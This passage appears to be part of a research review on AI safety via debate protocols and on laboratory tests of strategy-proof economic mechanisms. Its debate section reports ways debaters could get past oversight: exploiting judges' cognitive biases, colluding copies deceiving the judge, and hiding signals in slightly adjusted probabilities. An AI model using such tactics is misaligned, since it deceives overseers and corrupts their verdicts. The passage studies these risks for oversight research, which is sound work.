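When Alice's original claim is correct, Alice has a strategy that wins at least two times in three, whatever Bob does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also wrote out one of their theorems in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

The number of samples the judge needs depends on a constant, K, and not on the length of the computation. K measures how sharply the final answer responds to small shifts in people's judgements. The protocol stated by Holland and colleagues requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples, which is millions even when K is 1. The result is therefore useful for showing how the judge's work scales with task length, but not for estimating how many judges to hire.

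The greater limitation is that Alice has to write out the entire computation, and Bob has to be able to repeat it. Suppose a claim rests on 99 sub-claims, each of which rests on 99 more, and so on for three levels. The bottom level then has 970,299 sub-claims, and Alice must work through all of them. The 2018 protocol would examine only three sub-claims, one at each level, but only because a Bob with unlimited computing power would know which ones to examine.

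The second debater may also be unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. The protocols work if the computation would give the same result with a small share of the oracle's answers corrupted, or if the oracle's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

### Arguments that survive small errors

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to the problem of obfuscated arguments and proposed prover-estimator debate. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a sub-claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim. An estimator facing an obfuscated argument can place a little doubt on every sub-claim without having to find the flaw.

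This works only if the claim has a stable decomposition, meaning a way to divide it into sub-claims so that small errors in the sub-claims do not overturn the claim. Otherwise the same slight doubts would also defeat honest arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), points out that the guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones in two ways. (Jiawei Li is not the economist who proposed obvious strategy-proofness.) First, the guarantee holds only on average over a range of questions, so debaters trained to equilibrium could still be dishonest about a small share of them. Second, it relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one participant commits to a strategy and the other then plays a best response. The estimator has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy the prover might commit to, but that reply can depend on the prover's strategy in complicated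 ways. This may help little, just as a rock-paper-scissors player can always win by knowing the opponent's throw in advance but has no single throw that wins against every opponent.

The protocol that Li and colleagues propose handles the same stable problems without either weakness:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and states whether each is true. These statements must imply Alice's answer under a rule that everyone agreed at the start, such as majority vote.
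2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice must then defend that sub-claim in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of levels, a human judges the sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if the human agrees with Alice's answer to it.

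In their example, an AI system doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most sound papers in the field support it. Suppose Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If at most half actually do, then at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly listed. That is at least a quarter of Alice's list, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false entry by checking one listed paper at random. But if Alice lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure there is none.

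The same arithmetic works for any number of supporting papers out of 99.

| Papers Alice lists as support | False entries if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | at least 50 | at least 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | at least 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | at least 6 | at least 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | at least 1 | at least 2% | 50 |

With a limit of 4, Alice could argue from 66 papers but would lose immediately with 55 or 50. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements should not fail when one judgement is wrong.

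The sensitivity measure, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity, applies to any agreed rule. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 listed papers, overturning the majority takes 17 errors, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

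Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, enough of her sub-claims must be false to overturn it, so the weights of the false ones sum to at least 1, out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which ones are false. After d levels, the probability that Alice has already lost or is still defending a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d.

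With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. An honest Alice with a suitable decomposition never loses, so the debate can run many times, and a single loss by Alice is enough to reject the claim. About 293 runs catch a false claim 99% of the time, whereas checking everything would mean judging all 970,299 sub-claims at the lowest level.

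If the conclusion depends on every sub-claim being true, each one has a weight of 1, and the sensitivity equals the number of sub-claims. A mathematical proof that depends on all of its 100 lines has a sensitivity of 100. The false argument that N is prime has a sensitivity of only 2 at each level, because it always splits a range in half. But it has about a thousand levels, so one debate has about a 1 in 2^1000 chance of catching it. The protocol is practical only if both the sensitivity and the number of levels are small. A debater who has no stable argument for a claim loses, even if the claim is true.

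Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters, and their guarantee covers every individual question. Strictly, Bob's strategy is dominant only up to a small chance of failure. If Alice always hid the false claim in the same place and Bob knew this, he could catch it sooner than by picking at random, but the difference is negligible after enough runs.

| Protocol | Debaters' computing power | Problems covered | Questions covered | Form of guarantee |
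|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | unlimited | all of PSPACE | every one | dominant strategy |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | limited | computations that debaters can carry out in full | every one | dominant strategy |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | limited | those with stable decompositions | most, on average | Stackelberg |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | limited | those with stable decompositions | every one | dominant strategy |

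Li and colleagues also say that training for a dominant strategy is much more stable in practice than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is plausible, because a dominant strategy stays the best choice when the opponent changes, but they offer no experiment. Attempts to train prover-estimator debaters will be better evidence than the theory.

They also proved that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different. Then Bob and the judge together must put on the order of ρ^d questions to the human-judgement oracle. To be right 90% of the time with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, they need at least 52 questions. A checker that asks fewer must leave some set of decisive sub-claims mostly unexamined, and the errors could be there. The bound applies to each problem separately,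 so picking easier examples with the same sensitivity does not avoid it.

A better protocol would therefore need to use human judgement in some way other than asking questions. Protocols for computer programs gain a great deal by inspecting the program's code, but nobody can inspect a person's judgement that way. Li and colleagues leave open whether something between asking questions and inspecting code would help.

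The protocol also assumes that the agreed rule gives the right conclusion whenever the sub-claims are right. In the example, 66 papers might all support the assumption because they used the same flawed dataset, and a majority vote would count them as 66 separate pieces of evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the difficulty of combining correlated evidence as a reason why debate may not work for alignment research.

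### How much the judge must read

A judge who needs only one human answer may still have to read a long transcript to find out what to ask. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the bits (0s and 1s) that a judge must read from the question and the debate combined.

If the answer can depend on every bit of a question n bits long, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads three bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach at most seven different positions across all possible debates. For a question of a million bits, the judge needs about 20 reads just to be able to reach every position that might matter.

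The judge doesn't need to read many more bits than that. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates (elementary operations such as "and" or "or") can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then reads three more bits to check the gate's output against its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits in all.

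For harder problems, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, and then Alice writes out the computation the judge would have used to decide it. Bob again points to a faulty gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger version of PSPACE that allows some advice for each question length. Letting the judge read bits at random makes no meaningful difference.

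Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question takes only around 20 reads, however hard the problem. That figure is better taken as a rough order of magnitude, since their formula gives 43 if the original judge's computation needed a trillion gates. More importantly, the debaters in this model are unlimited, so the figure doesn't count the work of finding the faulty gate, which Bob does. The lower bound from Li and colleagues is much higher because it includes the questions that a limited Bob has to ask. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters as an open problem.

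### Whether debaters can learn from verdicts

A proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models the training itself. For each of a series of questions, a Proposer gives an answer and argues for it, a Responder argues against it, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know at first what will convince the judge, and they never see the correct answers. Lechner and colleagues count the Proposer's wrong answers.

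A Responder who faces a correct and well-argued answer loses whatever it says. In the worst case, this happens in every round, so comparing strategies by their worst-case number of losses makes every Responder strategy look equally good, including one that always supports the Proposer. In a small example, the Proposer has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with a wrong answer and a weak argument. If the Responder supports that answer, the Proposer wins and repeats the mistake forever.

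One remedy is to count only the losses that the Responder could have avoided, a quantity called regret. In the same example, this reduces the Proposer's expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. But in another example, opposing debaters who each minimize regret can be wrong on half of all questions, whereas debaters who cooperate are wrong at most once.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperating agents may deserve more attention. But their examples are small and artificial, and their cooperating debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible. People who propose debate set the debaters against each other because they worry that AI systems will not have that goal.

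### Debaters who know the same things

Lechner and colleagues also argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computing power than from what it has learned about the world. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, studies what debate adds when the two debaters have learned different things. The comparison is with RLAIF on a single model. If K is the best score the stronger model could reach alone, and η measures the useful knowledge that only the other model has, then

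gain from debate = √(K² + η²) − K

If both models have the same knowledge, η is zero and debate adds nothing. When η is small compared with K, the gain is tiny. For example, if K is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the gain is about 0.006. If η rises to 0.6, the gain is 0.2.

This result is compatible with the earlier theorems, in which two copies of the same system are enough, because Young's model has no judge who can be fooled. It gives every answer a fixed score and assumes that debate combines everything the two models know, so debate can help only by adding knowledge. In the earlier theorems, debate helps because an opponent shows the judge a flaw that the judge would have missed. Young's result is therefore a reason not to expect two identical models to know more together than one does alone, but it leaves open whether they can help a weak judge. The formula also requires scores that are linear in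 the models' internal representations, which is a strong simplification.

Young also shows that rewarding debaters too heavily for winning can stop them from combining what they know. Suppose an answer that uses both models' knowledge scores 10, an answer on which both play safe scores 6, and a mixture scores 2. Each debater receives this score plus a bonus for arguing only its own side. With a bonus of 3, the first debater gets more by cooperating (10) than by competing (9). With a bonus of 5, it gets 11 by competing, so both debaters compete and the answer scores only 6.

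### Biased judges, collusion and honest manipulation

In the protocol from Li and colleagues, the human's answers to the bottom-level questions define what is correct. The theorem still holds if people share a mistaken belief about those questions, but honest debaters following the rules will then lead them to a mistaken conclusion.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, and argue that researchers have barely examined the psychology of these judgements. Voudouris and others describe some of the known distortions in a 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. For instance, adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, and a number mentioned early can pull later estimates towards it. They warn that these distortions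 also affect the feedback developers use to train AI systems.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters could exploit readers' cognitive biases. Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story, then chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side, sometimes the correct one and sometimes not, used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence to sway the reader. On average, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

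The study may overstate the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could never point out the trick, which is what debate is supposed to encourage. All the debates came from four stories, and no single technique had a statistically significant effect. But nobody had trained these debaters to exploit the judges, and training might produce more effective techniques.

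In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) sketches a partial remedy for a judge who is wrong on a small share of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that share. With unlimited debaters, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive any errors of that size. But a judge who is wrong on a small share of the questions people normally face could be wrong on a large share of the strange questions that trained debaters steer towards. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate without an answer key. Irving replied that more careful judging could sometimes provide a check. Failing that, developers could raise the share of answers Bob may overrule until debate stopped being useful, then lower it a little, though Irving was not enthusiastic about this.

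A few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more mistakes in training. In the cooperative model from Lechner and colleagues, suppose debaters with a perfect judge could learn a task after at most d mistakes. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes on some tasks grows in proportion to k × d. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for k corrupted ones, the number of mistakes is roughly k plus smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues also give a method that keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd.

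Collusion is a separate problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that simple debate assumes both sides will really oppose each other, but advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. Debaters who care only about winning a single debate have no reason to collude, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. But two copies of a model could share a goal that matters more to both than who wins. The proofs leave out such goals, much as Vickrey's argument leaves out payments between bidders.

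Debaters can also do harm while following the rules, even when the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that there are usually many ways to win an honest debate, so a debater can choose which true facts to present, and in what order, to influence what the judge believes about something else. For example, an AI system defending a sound bridge design might pick true evidence that also favours a particular contractor.

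They demonstrate this with the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice's stated probabilities only have to be accurate to within a tolerance, about 1/600 when K is 1. Alice can therefore adjust its probabilities slightly to signal something unrelated to the question, and Bob will have no grounds for a successful challenge. Each adjustment reveals very little, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Holland and colleagues propose checking for consistent deviations over a run of steps. This limits this form of signalling but doesn't rule out others, and it adds to the judge's work.

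## Laboratory tests of strategy-proof rules with people and language models

Economists have tested strategy-proof rules on people since at least the 1980s. Nobody can observe a bidder's true value outside the laboratory, but an experimenter who sets how much a participant is paid for winning an item knows what an honest bid would be. Even in these simple experiments, many participants misreport, and how many do depends on both the rules and how they are presented.

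### Sealed bids and rising clocks

Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that people bid above their values in sealed second-price auctions, but tended to drop out of ascending auctions at prices close to their values. Li found in 2017 that people also played their dominant strategy more often in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones, and attributed this to clock auctions being obviously strategy-proof.

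The two auctions differ in another way that could also explain the result, as Zhang argues in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026). Suppose a bidder values an item at $3.50. Bidders must bid in whole dollars, up to a maximum of $7, and nobody wins if the top bids are equal. The best bid is $4. If the highest rival bid is $2 or less, all the bids below win at the same price, and if it is $7, none of them wins. In the remaining cases, the bidder's profit is:

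| Highest rival bid | Bid $3 | Bid $4 | Bid $5 | Bid $7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $4 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |
| $6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.50 |

Comparing a bid of $4 with one of $7 requires thinking through three cases in which the results differ, while comparing $4 with $3 or $5 requires thinking through only one. A bidder who keeps moving to a better neighbouring bid always ends up at $4. In a clock auction, bidders face one of these easy comparisons at each price, because they must either leave now or stay for one more step. In a sealed auction, they must choose a single number and may never compare neighbouring bids.

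Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated the two explanations in 2022 by adding a passive clock to Li's design. Participants submitted sealed bids, then watched a rising clock reveal the result. The rules of play were those of the sealed auction, so this version was not obviously strategy-proof. Zhang reports how much each change reduced the gap in untruthful bidding between the sealed auction and the full clock auction:

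| Change | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Show a rising clock after the sealed bids are in | about half |
| Let bidders decide as the price rises | a further 12%, not statistically significant |
| Let bidders see when their rivals leave | almost 40% |

Only the second change makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, and it had the smallest effect. The third change gives bidders information that should not affect their choices, since each bidder knows what the item is worth to them.

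Half of the improvement therefore came from a change in presentation, but why this helped is less clear. Participants may have started to compare neighbouring bids, as Zhang suggests, or learned from watching their own bids succeed and fail. The passive clock took about one round longer to help than the live clock, which fits both accounts, because nobody had seen a clock when they made their first bid. Zhang's theory also doesn't explain why people bid too high more often than too low.

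Explaining the rule in words can be less effective. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas told some bidders in a sealed auction that their rivals' bids set a price, and that their own bid determined only whether they bought at that price. This is the central step in the proof that bidding honestly is the best strategy. The explanation did not change how often people bid honestly in auctions with five bidders, although a similar explanation helped in a voting experiment.

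Experience may teach people something narrower than the theorem. In an experiment Harstad published in 2000, practising in clock auctions gave people some benefit in later sealed-bid auctions. Harstad thought they had mostly learned that overbidding loses money. In another experiment, Cason and Plott asked people to price a card they knew was worth two dollars, under a rule equivalent to a second-price auction against a random bid. Five out of six got the price wrong on their first try.

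A stronger guarantee does not always lead to more honest bidding. Kagel and Levin (2009) compared three auctions of several identical items. One was a sealed Vickrey auction. In the other two, the price rose and bidders reduced the number of items they wanted, and in one of these they could see rivals drop out. People bid most honestly in the version that showed rivals dropping out, even though honesty is only an equilibrium strategy there and is a dominant strategy in the other two.

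A winning line in chess can be obviously dominant and still hard to find, while in some other games the dominant choice is easy to find but not obviously dominant. In Zhang's example, two players each pick a number and receive their own number plus a large multiple of the other player's. If the numbers run from 0 to 10 and the multiple is 20, picking 10 is plainly best, because each step up adds 1 to the payoff whatever the other player does. But picking 10 can yield as little as 10, and picking 9 can yield as much as 209, so the game is not obviously strategy-proof.

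### Choosing from a list

Li's 2017 study also tested a simple matching rule called serial dictatorship, in which people choose items in order of priority. Each game had four participants and four items. In one version, each participant submitted a complete ranking and a computer made the choices for them. In the other, participants took turns choosing from the remaining items. The outcome matched the one dominant strategies would produce in 64% of games with rankings and 93% of games with turns. The most common mistake in the rankings was swapping the two best items.

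Taking turns makes the rule obviously strategy-proof, but it also means that people consider one choice at a time. Bó and Hakimov tested an intermediate version in which participants pick one item from a menu, may lose it to someone else, and then pick again from a smaller menu. Because they can lose a pick, this version isn't obviously strategy-proof. They also tested top trading cycles, a rule under which people trade the places where they have priority. Zhang gives these rates of truthful play:

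| Rule | Complete list | One pick at a time | Obviously strategy-proof version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
| Top trading cycles, simpler priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, more complex priorities | 35% | 55% | none exists |

In this experiment, obvious strategy-proofness increased truthful play but did not get people better items than picking one at a time. In serial dictatorship, a small and statistically insignificant rise in truthful play from 72% to 75% came with significantly better items, while the much larger rise to 98% brought no further improvement. Many mistakes do no harm, such as misordering two items that other people will take first. The share of honest reports is therefore an unreliable measure of how much harm the dishonest ones do.

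### An obviously strategy-proof rule that did not help

Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, asked pairs of people to divide 20 units. Each person had an ideal amount and earned 20 points minus the distance between that amount and what they received. The target allocation followed the uniform rule. If both people want more than 10 units, or both want less, each gets 10. Otherwise, the person whose ideal is closer to 10 gets their ideal amount, and the other gets the rest. For example, people with ideals of 3 and 13 would receive 7 and 13.

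The 160 participants used one of four procedures for 12 rounds. In every procedure, both people could see each other's ideal amounts.

| Procedure | Strongest guarantee | How often pairs reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Both report an ideal amount at the same time | strategy-proof | 48.7% |
| The division moves one unit at a time until someone stops it | obviously strategy-proof | 43.8% |
| One person reports, then the other replies | every equilibrium reaches the target | 53.9% |
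| Both report, but can see and respond to each other's tentative reports first | strategy-proof | 73.6% |

In the step-by-step procedure, people made the right move at individual steps more often than in any other version, but they had to get several steps right. For example, with ideals of 3 and 13, both people start at 10 and must each make three correct moves to reach 7 and 13. The second person must then stop. If each of the seven decisions were correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, the pair would reach the target only 48% of the time.

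With simultaneous reports, pairs can make more mistakes and still reach the target. In the same example, the first person can report anything from 0 to 7, provided the second reports 13. Brown and colleagues found that pairs often reached the right division without using their dominant strategies, because people guessed what the other would report and responded sensibly. For this pair of ideals, pairs succeeded 42.3% of the time with simultaneous reports and 23.9% with the step-by-step procedure.

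Live feedback helped because people's tentative reports predicted their final ones well, so participants could see the likely consequences of a report without working through every possibility. The feedback raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points without strengthening the formal guarantee.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the obviously strategy-proof procedure brought no large benefit than that it did harm. The procedure's 5-point disadvantage was not statistically significant. Its sessions also took place in 2021, while the others took place in 2017, and only 24 people used the version with live feedback. Participants could see each other's ideals, which may have made the simultaneous procedure easier than it would be in a market where people keep their preferences private.

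### Paying people to state what they believe

Researchers use scoring rules to learn how likely people think an event is. A scoring rule pays people based on the probability they state and what then happens, and is meant to make honest answers the best strategy. Older rules paid varying amounts of money, which gave people who disliked risk a reason to state probabilities closer to 50%. The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui introduced in 2013, avoids this by offering a single fixed prize, so a person's answer affects only their chance of winning it.

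Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule with an $8 prize. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and participants stated the probability, q, that it had chosen red. They then won the prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. If the true probability of red is p, the overall chance of winning is

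(1 − p + p²) − (q − p)²

The first bracket does not depend on the answer. The second term is a penalty that disappears only when q equals p, so anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should answer honestly, however they feel about risk. When the true probability is 80%, the options are:

| Stated probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
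| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honesty is best, but someone who says 70% instead of 80% lowers their overall chance by only one percentage point, while their chance if the urn turns out to be blue rises by 15 points. That can appeal to someone who wants to hedge or has trouble combining the two columns.

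Each participant, an undergraduate at the University of Pittsburgh, played ten rounds. In each round they gave one answer before seeing any evidence and two more after drawing balls from the chosen urn. The first answer is the cleanest test because the experimenters had already told participants the true probability, so they only had to repeat it.

Everyone also heard that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in how much they learned about the payments. Danz and colleagues counted a first answer as false if it differed from the stated probability.

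| What participants learned about the payments | False answers | False answers when the true probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the rule, without the resulting chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

In the fully informed group, 15% gave the true probability in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the group that got no details. The fully informed group's false answers were off by about 17 percentage points on average. When the true probability was not 50%, about 54% of the false answers moved towards 50% and about 33% moved towards the nearer extreme. Some participants later explained that answering 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

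Another group started without any details but saw its chances of winning after each round. This experience with the incentives made the group less honest, raising its rate of false answers from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

These comparisons are the first of two tests that Danz and colleagues propose for behavioural incentive compatibility. If a mechanism's incentives encourage honesty, people who know more about those incentives should be more honest. The binarized scoring rule fails this test because full information about the incentives almost doubled the rate of false answers.

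The second test drops the question about beliefs. The experimenters told 162 participants how likely each colour was, then asked them to choose from the pairs of winning chances in the table above and the matching pairs for lower answers. If the incentives work as the theory assumes, most people should choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When red had a 20% chance, fewer than a third did, while 50.6% chose a pair that was too close to the centre and 19.8% chose one that was too extreme. Most people also chose wrongly when red had a 30% chance.

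The two tests detect different problems. A mechanism might fail the first because people find the explanation confusing. The second gives people the bare options and shows whether they want what the designer thinks they want. In their 2024 review, Danz and colleagues call tests of behaviour inside a mechanism indirect and tests of the incentives themselves direct. They conclude that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs are not behaviourally incentive compatible.

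False answers can change the conclusions of other research. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, using the binarized scoring rule to measure how confident people were of winning a tournament. When participants had no details of the payments, men rated their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women with similar scores did. When participants had full details, the gap was about 4 points and not statistically significant. A researcher who used only the second version might have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

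Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the main result, the bias towards the centre. Their work doesn't show whether new participants would behave in the same way.

One response would be to hide the details. This produced the most accurate answers, and only one of the 60 people who weren't shown the details asked to see them afterwards. But they were following the experimenters' advice rather than responding to the incentives. Danz and colleagues would prefer simpler questions with larger penalties for a wrong answer. For example, a researcher who only needs to know whether someone puts a probability above 30% could ask just that. The answer contains less information, but people may be more likely to give it honestly.

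### Medical students and a familiar rule

Undergraduates in a laboratory have little practice with unusual rules and little money at stake. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, therefore studied American medical students who had just made a major career decision by ranking hospital training programmes in the national match. The match uses a modified form of deferred acceptance. After submitting their rankings but before learning the results, 1,714 students from 25 medical schools took part in an online experiment with the same rule.

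Each participant competed with 49 simulated students for places at five imaginary programmes. A place paid between $7.50 and $50 in gift cards, and participants who didn't get a place received $5. Everyone had some chance of getting into every programme, so the best strategy was to list all five from the highest payment to the lowest.

Of the 1,714 students, 399 (23.3%) misreported. About two thirds of these listed all five programmes in the wrong order, and most of the others left some out. On average, students who misreported earned $18.20 and the rest earned $22.80. Misreporting does not account for the whole difference, because students with low assigned test scores were both more likely to misreport and less likely to get a good place.

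Scores were assigned at random, so the experiment could measure their effect on honesty. In the second-lowest tenth of scores, 28.6% of students misreported, compared with 14.0% in the second-highest tenth. Students who did better on a reasoning test were also more likely to be honest. Students who had taken advice from the match's own website were about 10 percentage points more likely to be honest, after accounting for other factors. But students chose their own sources of advice, so the website may have attracted people who already understood the rule.

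Distrust of the organisers explains little of the misreporting, since 97.3% of students trusted them to run the match honestly. Although 63.4% of students did not trust others to rank programmes truthfully, these students were no more likely to misreport than the rest.

Students who said they had misreported their preferences in the real match also misreported more often in the experiment, at a rate of 33.0% compared with 22.6% for the rest. This makes it less likely that students were just careless because only a small gift card was at stake, but it doesn't establish how many misreported when their careers were at stake. About half of the invited students did not complete the study or failed its checks.

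### Confusion, loss aversion and dislike of a low placement

The simplest explanation for these results is that people do not understand the rules, but some may understand them and want something the theorem leaves out. A designer can help confused participants find their dominant strategy by explaining the rules better. If participants care about more than the item they receive, however, honesty may not be their dominant strategy, and explaining the theorem would mislead them.

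Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, work out what would happen if students judged their results against what they had expected. Suppose a student is sure of a place at a safe school and has a chance p of getting into a popular school that is worth D more to them. Listing the popular school first changes the student's expected satisfaction by

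pD − Λp(1 − p)D

The first term is the usual benefit of having a chance at the better school. The second is the expected loss from disappointment, where Λ measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. The student benefits from listing the popular school only if Λ(1 − p) is less than 1. If p is 10%, D is 4 and Λ is 2, the student gains 0.40 from the chance of admission but loses 0.72 to expected disappointment, and so does better by leaving the popular school off the list.

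The theory allows a misreport only if any schools that the student prefers to the one listed first appear in reverse order and all the other schools appear in their true order. If the true order is A, B, C, a student could have a reason to submit B, A, C or C, B, A, but never A, C, B. Meisner and von Wangenheim found that the most common errors in Li's data fit this pattern. But Zhang would also expect someone who never compared neighbouring lists to swap the top two items, so these errors do not show which explanation is right.

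Loss aversion or confusion could also explain the behaviour of the medical students with low assigned scores. A student who expects to miss the best programme has more reason to avoid disappointment, but a confused student might believe that it helps to list an easier programme first, as it does under some other matching rules. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tried to test the role of expectations by asking half the students where they thought they would match and reminding them of their answer as they made their lists. This had no detectable effect, which is only weak evidence against loss aversion because the other half probably had expectations too. The link with reasoning scores is better evidence that confusion plays some part.

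People might also dislike getting something they ranked low, regardless of what they expected to get. Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, tested this with real goods. Participants first put a value on 20 items, then ranked five of them: a backpack, a water bottle, a notebook, a mug and a pack of pens. After the mechanism gave each person one item, they valued it again. If the ranking itself affects satisfaction, people should raise their valuation of an item they ranked first and lower it for one they ranked last.

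Under serial dictatorship, the average change ranged from +$2.87 for first-ranked items to -$0.69 for fifth-ranked ones. Another group used the Boston mechanism, which considers the people who ranked a place first before anyone else. In that group, first-ranked items gained only about $0.60 and the averages showed no clear pattern, although a statistical model that adjusted for other factors found an effect of rank.

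People's valuations of a mug or a notebook are likely to be imprecise, which could explain part of this pattern more simply. Someone who undervalued an item at first might rank it highly on further thought, and would then value it more the second time even if rankings had no effect on satisfaction.

Only about 40% of participants ranked the goods in line with their earlier valuations, compared with about 60% honest rankings in Li's serial dictatorship and 55% to 85% in earlier experiments with deferred acceptance. Kloosterman and Troyan note that we should expect this if people care about rank. They also point out that a confused participant who sees a cash value beside each option may copy the order of the values, which is also the honest answer. With real goods there are no values to copy, so experiments with assigned values may make people look more honest than they would be elsewhere.

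None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. Loss aversion and dislike of a low placement are about matches, so they can't explain why people put the wrong price on a card worth two dollars. Confusion alone can't easily explain the results for the binarized scoring rule, because people who knew nothing about the payments answered quite accurately. Danz and colleagues estimate that, when the true probability was not 50%, about 38% of the fully informed group's false answers came from the task itself, roughly 25% from difficulty in combining the two chances of winning, and the remaining 37% from other features of the incentives. Some of that 37% could still be confusion, because the calculator may not have removed all of the difficulty.

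### From the laboratory to markets and language models

These error rates apply to particular people, stakes and instructions, all of which differ in a real market. Bidders may have years of practice or professional advice, which could make them more honest. They also have to work out what they want, which is harder than reading it off a screen. When Danz and colleagues asked for probabilities that participants had to calculate from evidence, only 6.9% of answers were exactly right, excluding cases where the evidence settled the matter. When people have to work out their answers, an observer can't easily tell a dishonest answer from an honest mistake. Laboratory results are more useful for comparing two versions of a rule than for predicting how many people will misreport in a market.

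These experiments tested only people, so their error rates are even weaker evidence about language models. The methods should be easier to apply to models. For the first test of Danz and colleagues, a researcher could keep the scoring rule fixed, vary how much of it the prompt explains, and check whether the model becomes more honest. For the second, the researcher could give the model only the pairs of winning chances and ask it to choose among them.

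A model may know from textbooks that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction, so a correct bid could reflect memory rather than an ability to work out the best bid under an unfamiliar rule. Small changes to the rules help to distinguish memory from reasoning. In Zhang's auction with whole-dollar bids, for example, the best bid for a bidder whose value is $3.50 is $4.

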